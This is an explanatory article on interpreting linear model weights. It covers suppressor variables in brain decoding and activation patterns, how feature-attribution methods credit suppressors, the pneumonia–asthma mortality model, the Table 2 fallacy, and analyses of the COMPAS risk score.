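An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, often several dozen. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. For many years most researchers analysed each electrode or voxel separately, checking whether its activity changed with what the person was doing. A decoder instead predicts what the person is doing from all the electrodes or voxels together. For example, someone might imagine moving the left hand in some trials and the right hand in others. The analyst codes left as −1 and right as +1, fits one weight per electrode or voxel, and predicts "right" whenever the weighted sum is above zero.

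A weighted combination of sensors can beat any single sensor because the weights can cancel noise that several sensors share, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. For a device that lets a paralysed person communicate, only accurate decoding matters. But each weight also corresponds to a location in or on the head, so researchers could plot the weights as a map of the brain. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) describe this as the usual next step after fitting a decoder, and warn that such maps are hard to interpret, partly because the inputs are highly correlated.

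*A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis* describes the common interpretation that the size of a voxel's weight gives its importance for telling two tasks apart, and that a positive weight means the voxel is more active during the first task. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a map of these weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

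### Two sensors and one signal

Their simplest example has two sensors. Sensor 1 records the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. Sensor 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives s exactly, so the perfect decoder has weights of 1 and −1. Nothing at sensor 2 changes with the signal, but on a map of the weights the two places would look equally important, and the tissue at sensor 2 would seem to become less active when the signal is present.

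Sensor 2 is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome but gets a non-zero coefficient because it cancels noise in another variable. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, sensor 1 alone explains half the variance of s, sensor 2 alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it.

In another of their examples, a sensor that carries no signal gets twice the weight of the one that does, and both weights are positive. The best decoder's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the task, compared with 0.83 for the informative sensor alone and 0.04 for the other. The uninformative sensor's weight is larger partly because its readings are much smaller. With standardised readings, its weight would be less than half that of the informative sensor. When there are only two standardised variables and one is a pure suppressor, the suppressor's weight is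 −ρ times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them, so it is always smaller in magnitude.

That limit disappears with more sensors. If ten sensors each record s + d plus a little noise of their own, the best decoder gives each a weight of about 0.1 and the sensor that records only d a weight of about −1. The largest weight on the map, in absolute value, would then belong to the only sensor that records no signal.

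### Why sparsity does not help

It might seem that a lasso penalty would remove a variable that has no correlation with the outcome. With weights w₁ and w₂, the decoder's error is (1 − w₁)s − (w₁ + w₂)d, so the lasso minimises

½(1 − w₁)² + ½(w₁ + w₂)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

As long as both sensors are in the model, the solution is w₁ = 1 − 2λ and w₂ = −1 + 3λ.

| λ | Weight of sensor 1 | Weight of sensor 2 | Variance of s left unexplained |
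|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 56% |

The lasso drops sensor 2 only when λ reaches 1/3, or 0.29 if the analyst standardises the readings first. At that point the decoder misses more than half of the signal, so nobody choosing λ for accurate prediction would set it that high. Sensor 2 stays in because the lasso excludes variables based on their covariance with the residual, not with the outcome. Once sensor 1 is in the formula, the residual contains some of the disturbance, which is exactly what sensor 2 measures.

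The remedies from genetics do not help either. Stability selection would keep sensor 2 because the lasso selects it in almost every resample. SuSiE should also report it, because the true coefficient of sensor 2 is −1.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model, such as a decoder, computes the signal from the sensor readings. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in the readings, with one number per sensor for how strongly, and in which direction, the signal appears there. They call these numbers the activation pattern, and proved that every linear decoder has exactly one matching forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. If the decoder extracts several signals at once, the patterns are

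A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

where W contains the weights, Σₓ the variances and covariances of the sensors, and Σŝ those of the decoder's outputs. With a single output, this amounts to taking each sensor's covariance with the output and dividing by the output's variance.

In the two-sensor example, sensor 1 has a variance of 2, sensor 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output is s, with a variance of 1. The weights of 1 and −1 therefore become

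sensor 1: (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 1
sensor 2: (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

which correctly places the signal at sensor 1 only.

To test the method on a larger problem, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regression, a linear model for outcomes with two categories, and measured how closely each map correlated with the true location of the signal:

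| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the outcome | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The lasso's map was sparse but less accurate than the ridge map. All the weight maps had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Those weights recurred across data sets and would have passed a significance test, so an analyst would not have spotted the problem by checking stability or p-values. Each sensor's covariance with the outcome worked as well as the activation patterns.

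The simulated data came from the kind of linear forward model that the method assumes, so some success was expected. A more independent check used a recording from 59 electrodes on a person who sat in a parked car for five minutes with eyes closed. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles per second that appears when people relax. For each component, they looked for the single point in the brain that would best explain the map of its activation pattern, and did the same for the map of its weights. For the activation patterns, the maps that such points would produce correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the actual maps, and the points lay in motor and visual areas known to generate these rhythms. For the weights, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56, and the best points lay as close to the surface as the search allowed; they would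 have been in the skull and the skin if the search had included them.

The transformation is now a routine step. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights can be non-zero in places with no relevant signal, just to cancel correlated noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with a version of the two-sensor example in which both weights are +1.

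### What the pattern assumes

An activation pattern's accuracy depends on the decoder it is computed from. Haufe and colleagues warn that if some noise remains in the decoder's output, sensors that record the noise will also appear in the pattern. The lasso leaves such noise in the output, and in this example the pattern gets worse as a larger penalty λ makes the weights sparser. At λ = 0.1, the pattern's values for sensors 1 and 2 are in the ratio 9 to 1, instead of 1 and 0. At λ = 1/3, the lasso drops sensor 2, so the output is a third of sensor 1's reading, including the disturbance, and the pattern gives sensor 2 half the value of sensor 1.

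For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each sensor's covariance with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that decoding then provides no information about location beyond what the older sensor-by-sensor analysis could provide. The transformation is more useful when the outcome is unknown, as with the alpha rhythm, because the analyst has to extract the signal before relating the sensors to it.

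The pattern therefore describes marginal associations, so if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight the places where the other occurs. Haufe and colleagues accept this weakness because those places are associated with the outcome. A similar map of genes in breast cancer data would highlight the thousands that correlate with proliferation, and a similar map of genetic variants would highlight every neighbour of a causal variant.

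The pattern can also be misleading when the weights are correct. In the earlier athlete example, least squares recovers the true effects of eating and exercise, but in the pattern, exercise would go with slightly more weight gain. If exercise had a slightly stronger effect, it would count as a suppressor variable by the usual statistical definition.

Both examples have two positively correlated variables with weights of opposite sign, but they differ in the direction of cause and effect. Eating and exercise change body weight, whereas the signal in the brain changes the sensor readings. Haufe and colleagues make a related point about optogenetics, a technique for switching brain cells on and off with light. There the experimenter controls the brain activity and measures the resulting behaviour, so the forward model has to describe the behaviour.

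### Explanation methods that credit the suppressor

Many methods are meant to measure how important each input is to a model, including models far more complicated than a weighted sum. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that such a method should, at minimum, rate a variable as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. In their motivating example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees a weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. When they tested popular methods on simulated images, most could not distinguish important variables from suppressors.

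Two common tests of importance show why, since both give sensor 2 half the importance of sensor 1. Shuffling sensor 2's readings among the trials raises the decoder's mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling sensor 1's raises it to 4. Setting a sensor's weight to zero raises the error to 1 for sensor 2 and to 2 for sensor 1.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for more than a dozen such scores in a similar problem with two variables, one of them a pure suppressor. A selection:

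| Method | What it looks at | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output when one input changes | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy when one input is shuffled | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around one case | Yes |
| SHAP | Average contribution of an input as inputs are added in every possible order | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change of the inputs that alters the decision | Yes |
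| Activation pattern | Covariance of one input with the output | No |
| M-plot | Average output at each value of one input | No |
| FIRM | How much that average output varies | No |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the good results to the use of statistics from the training data, including the correlations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of SHAP that takes the correlations into account also gives the suppressor non-zero importance. The three methods in the table that pass relate one input to the output without holding the others fixed. A fourth method, which divides the explained variance among the inputs, passes only in a shortcut form. When the analyst refits the model for each subset of inputs, as the method's inventors intended, the suppressor gets a non-zero share. These results concern a linear problem and a suppressor with no relation to the outcome, and Wilming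 and colleagues expect real suppressors to have some relation to it.

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether reducing or removing correlations between pixels beforehand improves explanations. They compared five transformations for doing this, using 16 explanation methods and small images in which the model had to recognise a shape against a background. On average, the best three transformations brought the explanations almost to the level reached with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied a lot between methods and models.

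The two-sensor example suggests one reason. The standard transformation, which keeps each new variable as close as possible to an original one, turns the weights of 1 and −1 into 0.89 and −0.45. The new version of sensor 2 still has a weight about half as large in magnitude as that of sensor 1, because the transformation mixed some of the signal into it.

Two 2025 papers extend activation patterns beyond linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, by Clark, Wilming and colleagues, adapts them to models that add up a curve for each variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, takes a linear approximation around a single case, such as LIME produces, and converts its weights into a pattern using similar cases from the training data. In one test of this method, the outcome depended on the product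 of two hidden signals, and a third input recorded only the noise in the first two inputs. LIME, SHAP and the gradient gave the third input substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none.

### What it means for a model to use a sensor

The decoder does use sensor 2, as its weight of −1 correctly shows. If the sensor came loose and recorded nothing, the output would be s + d, and the predictions would be no better than guessing the average every time. An engineer deciding which sensors need a backup should therefore look at the weights. The activation pattern would be dangerously misleading for that purpose, because sensor 2's value of 0 would make it look unnecessary. The surgeon needs the pattern because it correctly shows where the signal is.

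*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction between two versions of SHAP. The first changes one input while holding the others fixed, and is better at finding changes that will alter the model's prediction. The second lets correlated inputs share the credit, and it recovered more of the genes that truly mattered than the first when applied to a lasso model of gene activity.

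Even saying that the decoder "uses" sensor 2 is ambiguous. If the heartbeat grows stronger, both sensors change but the decoder's output stays the same, because the weight on sensor 2 cancels the heartbeat's effect. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex or race. The weight alone does not show whether the model relies on a link between that attribute and work performance or removes the attribute's influence from another variable. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in images, which a model may use as a shortcut to the answer or subtract as a nuisance.

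Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on researchers who invent an explanation algorithm and then treat its output as the definition of importance. They want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and test methods on data for which the right answer is known. Their criticism includes sparse linear models. They grant that sparsity leaves fewer variables to investigate, but point out that a variable with a non-zero weight may still be a suppressor.

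Their minimum standard, that an important variable must be related to the outcome, makes sense for scientific discovery. It is less convincing as a general requirement for checking models, because the engineer with the loose sensor needs a method that violates it. They recognise, however, that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs different information from a regulator or a doctor.

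The standard also gives little information about variables that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that looking at one variable at a time is not enough, using the example of an outcome that is the product of two independent variables. The example needs values of −1 and +1, because with the 0 and 1 they use, each variable is informative by itself. But when variables are considered together, suppressors appear important again.

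They illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Although breakfast has no connection with diabetes, a reading of 130 makes diabetes almost certain after 20 units of carbohydrate and very unlikely after 100, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. The best model therefore has a negative weight on carbohydrates, and ordinary Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP approximates, make a big breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

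Martin and Haufe change the calculation to treat the other variables as if someone had set them from outside. If a technician typed a glucose value of 130 into the record, the size of the breakfast would carry no information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of exactly zero. Glucose still gets credit for the precision gained by knowing about breakfast. In a second simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective when the model also contained two measures of blood sugar, and the new method restored the expected direction.

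The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and researchers rarely have one they can trust. The number of combinations to evaluate also doubles with every added variable, which rules out an exact calculation for 64 electrodes. And the method assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two or more of the recorded ones.

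## Pneumonia and asthma: when the missing variable was never recorded

An unrecorded variable caused a well-known failure in medical machine learning. In the 1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which was cheaper and more comfortable. Several of their models associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

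### The patients and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Medical experts chose 46 of the more than 250 items in each record because they knew or suspected that these were related to death. The 46 included age, asthma, cancer, breathing rate and blood tests, but none described the treatment a patient received.

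The team fitted eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules, to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. All eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed much more in size. One was a sparse logistic regression with nine variables, small enough to use on paper, while the neural network had about 600 weights.

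The asthma finding became known through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by a group that included one of the original researchers. It reports that the rule learner produced a rule that asthmatic patients had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient. The paper attributes this to hospitals usually sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. The original team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and considered them too risky to use on patients. It used logistic regression instead, where it could correct the error by changing one coefficient.

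The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures on who received intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect it. The data covered only hospital patients, so another possible explanation is that doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia. Those patients might have done well at home, but patients saved by intensive care would not have.

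### When the coefficient is right and when it is dangerous

Some invented numbers show how treatment can reverse the sign. Suppose intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters, and doctors give it to most asthmatics but few others:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 12% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Patients who receive intensive care | 90% | 20% |
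| Deaths in the hospital's records | 6.5% | 10.2% |

The 6.5% is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, and the 10.2% is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 12%. A linear model with asthma as its only variable gives it a coefficient of −3.7 percentage points.

This resembles the flu example, where the omitted variable, frailty, made people more likely to get vaccinated. Here the omitted variable is intensive care, which is a consequence of asthma because doctors are more likely to give it to patients who have asthma. In this hospital, patients with asthma really are less likely to die, because of that care.

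A manager who wants to forecast next year's deaths under the same care should therefore use the coefficient of −3.7. But suppose the hospital uses the model to decide who gets intensive care, and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All the asthmatics go home, and 20% of them die instead of 6.5%. A hundred places in intensive care would prevent 15 deaths if given to asthmatics but only 9 if given to other patients, yet the model ranks the other patients as more urgent. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem if doctors were still treating asthmatics the old way.

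The Pittsburgh team knew it was making a strong assumption. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach depended on patients with a very low risk of death in hospital also having a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had stated the same assumption for the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Their doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low risk, and one set of rules achieved it, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 patients it rated low risk. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the figure doesn't show how many of the survivors would have died at home.

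Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomising doctors instead, so that only some would see the model's advice. The team's later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The assumption may therefore be good enough for most patients even if it fails for asthmatics.

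The 2005 study also used better data. Its 2,287 patients included people treated at home, and it counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock as a bad outcome, alongside death and severe complications. A patient whom intensive care had saved from one of these emergencies therefore no longer looked low-risk. But nobody knows how the patients treated in hospital would have fared at home. The best neural network would have sent 394 of the test patients home, and 132 of them had been in hospital.

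Adding treatment to the model's variables would not fully solve the problem either. Doctors also send patients who look very ill to intensive care, and the record may not include that impression. Intensive care could then get a positive coefficient and seem to cause deaths.

### What reading the model revealed and missed

The case also supports using readable models. People noticed the asthma rule because they could read it, while a neural network could have gone into use with the same error. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks but worried that there might be similar errors it didn't know about, for example if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care. Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that even a very accurate model trained on a million patients is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it.

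A readable model lost little or no accuracy here. Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the data on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Their model reached 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is hard to read.

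They also mention a much larger gap in the 2005 data, where the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. That comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on fewer patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that their way of selecting variables caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the neural network's score.

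But reading a model doesn't reveal every error. In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not recognised these patterns, even though some of their models were readable. The predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked healthy, so the missing result was a proxy for the doctors' judgement.

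Readers also tend to notice only coefficients that surprise them. If 60% of the asthmatics in the invented hospital received intensive care instead of 90%, their death rate would be 11%, against 10.2% for the others, so asthma would get a coefficient of +0.8 points. Doctors would expect a positive sign and probably wouldn't question it, although the difference in death rates without intensive care is 8 points.

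One can also test a black box by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and seeing how the prediction changes. With 46 variables this takes little work, so a readable model has less of an advantage than the story suggests. But in a neural network the change may differ from patient to patient, whereas a linear model has one asthma coefficient for all patients.

### Deleting or editing the coefficient

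Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or making it positive. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes software that lets doctors make such edits with a few clicks. In its example, a doctor moves the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0. The scores are logarithmic, so −0.2 means 18% lower odds of death. Wang, Kale and colleagues made the same edit with a physician. They call it conservative, since the correct score for asthma may well be positive, and say that further experiments are needed.

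Suppose one in ten patients at the invented hospital has asthma. The average death rate is then 9.8%, and the edited model predicts this risk for asthmatics. That is closer than 6.5% to their 20% risk without intensive care, but still only about half of it. The editor cannot work out from the hospital's data how large the coefficient should be. The edit even makes the model look less accurate on that data, because 6.5% of the asthmatics in it died and any higher prediction fits worse.

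Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model can bring the error back through a correlated variable. Suppose that 80% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients wheeze, and that wheezing affects neither the risk of death nor the treatment. Wheezing has a coefficient of zero when asthma is in the model, but becomes a proxy for asthma when asthma is removed. Since 8.5% of wheezing patients die, compared with 10.1% of the rest, wheezing then looks protective. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that removing a variable and retraining the model would change the remaining terms. The same happens when the lasso drops asthma, so a zero coefficient for asthma doesn't mean that the error is gone.

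Setting the coefficient to zero and leaving the others as they are is safer, but that can fail too. If doctors had recorded asthma for only half of the asthmatics, wheezing would have had a negative coefficient before any edit, and editing the asthma term would not change it. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes how to measure the importance of groups of correlated variables in models like Caruana's. An editor could use such groups to look for other terms that need the same correction.

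The pneumonia data contain an even closer link. One of the 46 variables is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten, and asthma is on that list. If the count is simply the sum of the ten yes-or-no variables, a linear model cannot separate it from them. Here are two sets of invented coefficients:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on asthma | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Coefficient on the number of diseases | +0.1 | −0.2 |
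| Total change in score from having asthma | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total change after setting the asthma coefficient to zero | +0.1 | −0.2 |

If the coefficients on the other nine diseases are all 0.3 higher in model B, the two models make identical predictions for every patient. But the same edit raises an asthmatic patient's score in model A and lowers it in model B. The asthma finding doesn't depend on this ambiguity, because the rule that Caruana and colleagues quote mentions only asthma. Anyone editing the model, however, needs to check how the edit changes the whole prediction.

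Editing can also hide problems from later readers, because once someone has removed every surprising coefficient, readers can no longer use surprise to find errors like the one about asthma. Wang, Kale and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists, all of whom had seen implausible patterns in their own models. Two who worked in finance had to remove such patterns because they are hard to explain to loan applicants, and lenders must explain their decisions. In a test model, people with very little debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying a loan. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with credit, but two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One of these two also worried that editors could add whatever relationship they liked.

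### The Table 2 fallacy

Suppose the invented hospital had recorded intensive care, and an analyst fitted a model that multiplies risks. Intensive care would multiply the risk of death by 0.25, and asthma would multiply it by 1.67. The 0.25 is the total effect of intensive care, but the 1.67 is only the direct effect of asthma, which compares asthmatics with other patients who receive the same care. Asthmatics receive intensive care more often, and when this is included, their risk is 6.5/10.2, or 0.64 times that of the others. A reader who took 1.67 for the total effect would wrongly expect a higher death rate among asthmatics.

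*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the second table in many medical papers. The first table usually describes the patients, and the second often lists every coefficient from one regression, which can lead readers to interpret them all as effects of the same kind.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the model includes all three variables. If nothing is missing from the model, the coefficient on HIV is its total effect. The coefficient on smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient on age leaves out its effects through smoking and through HIV.

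Suppose that an unrecorded variable, such as stress, affects smoking and stroke but not HIV. The coefficient on HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the influence of stress. The coefficient on smoking is wrong, because it includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient on age is wrong too, even if age and stress are unrelated in the population. If both make people smoke more, then among people who smoke equally, the younger ones tend to be under more stress. Comparing people of different ages who smoke equally therefore also means comparing people under different levels of stress.

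One remedy is to fit a separate model for each question. Under the original assumptions, a model with all three variables gives the total effect of HIV, one with smoking and age gives the total effect of smoking, and one with age alone gives the total effect of age. Another remedy is to report only the coefficient that the study was designed to estimate. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* illustrates the fallacy using data on nearly three million Californian births, and reports that it remained common.

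Among recent guides, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that the other coefficients are not worth reporting, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* says that researchers should not interpret them as meaningful. Westreich and Greenland are less strict and accept direct effects in the table if the text labels them as such, since other researchers may need them, for example to estimate how large the error could be in a study without data on smoking.

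*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes a related mistake with correlated measures of social position. Readers who treat each coefficient as the separate effect of one measure overlook what the measures have in common, which may be the most important part.

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the fallacy to adjusting every variable in a regression for the same set of others, although each may need a different set. With the lasso, the analyst doesn't even choose that set. In the stroke example, the lasso might drop HIV because few people are infected. Apart from shrinkage, the coefficient on smoking would then change from a direct effect to a total effect, and the formula wouldn't indicate the change.

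## The COMPAS risk score: explaining a secret model with a linear approximation

American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company that owns it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret, so outsiders have tried to explain it with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the scores. When input variables are correlated, a surrogate can imitate the scores well even if it uses different variables from the original model.

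### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that race is not one of the questions, but that the formula includes education and employment. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

In 2016 the news organisation tested the scores for racial bias. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched these to criminal records and fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 people scored before trial. The outcome was whether a defendant had a medium or high score instead of a low one. Leaving out the terms for other racial groups, the coefficients were:

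| Variable | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 |
| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour, not a felony | −0.311 |
| Female | 0.221 |
| New offence in the next two years | 0.686 |
| Constant | −1.526 |

A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or 1.61. From this coefficient, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure fits one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new offence. The formula gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and a 25.9% chance if he is Black, which is 45% higher. For an otherwise similar man under 25 with five prior offences, the chances are 75.5% and 83.3%, which is 10% higher.

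The news story told readers that the test had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offences, age and gender.

 

ProPublica noted in the same story that Northpointe disputed the analysis. With a standard error of 0.069, the coefficient is clearly not due to chance. But it could be positive because the formula uses answers that are correlated with race but missing from the regression, or because the regression wrongly models how the score depends on age.

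### The curve in age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) pursued the second possibility in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score (before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale) is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire. Only the two age variables can lower it. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone arrested for the first time who has zero on every subscale. If the documentation is right and the data contain such people at most ages, a plot of the lowest scores against age should form a straight line.

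They follow a curve instead. Each year of age lowers the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.033 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. The violence score bends more sharply, falling by 0.205 points a year below age 22 but only 0.026 above 48. The team could not check its assumption for every subscale, because it lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on drug use. But the assumption is plausible, because the lower edge of the plot is smooth and at many ages several people share exactly the same lowest score.

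ProPublica's regression grouped age into three bands, which assumes that the score changes abruptly between bands and stays constant within them. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages are in the middle band, so the regression treats them as equal, but on the reconstructed curve a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old. The regression can attribute part of that difference to a variable correlated with age, such as race.

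Suppose the score depended only on age, falling by 0.05 points per year, and Black defendants in the middle age band were three years younger on average than white defendants. Within that band, a regression of the score on race would give a coefficient of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, even though the formula does not include race. This is omitted-variable bias, and the omitted variable is the defendant's exact age.

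The example shows how a race coefficient can arise, but not how much of the 0.477 arose this way. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression with the same bands but processed the records themselves, and got a coefficient of 0.521. They then subtracted the age curve from the raw general score and predicted the remainder from age and criminal history, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

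Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the earlier example with two correlated variables, leaving out one with a substantial effect also hardly changed the predictions. Here, adding race lowers the error from 0.573 to 0.562, which reduces the mean squared error by about 0.0125. For race to produce that reduction in a linear model, the predictions for otherwise identical defendants must differ by at least about 0.22 points between some pair of racial groups. For a young defendant, an age difference of about four years has the same effect. The missing questions on work, education and drugs could account for this gap, so it doesn't show that the formula uses race.

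Rudin and colleagues themselves cite the missing questions as an objection to every attempt to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's data. They make a good case that the regression could not establish a dependence on race. Their claim that ProPublica's conclusion was wrong is less secure, because their own analysis lacked the same questions.

### What the reply leaves standing

If the regression had described age correctly, its race coefficient would have shown whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records. That is a fair question about a risk score, but it differs from asking what the formula contains. One of ProPublica's variables, whether a defendant committed a new offence in the next two years, cannot have been an input because nobody knew it when the score was calculated. Including it makes sense only for comparing the scores of people who later behaved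 alike.

ProPublica also reported a separate finding that involves no coefficients. For 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up, it counted how often the score had been wrong:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those with no new offence | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those with a new offence | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
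| New offence, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The age curve does not change these counts, which Rudin and colleagues address with a different argument. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, and wrongly cleared white defendants more often by about the same margin. The gaps for COMPAS are about twice as large, so the age difference between the groups could explain some of the disparity but probably not all of it.

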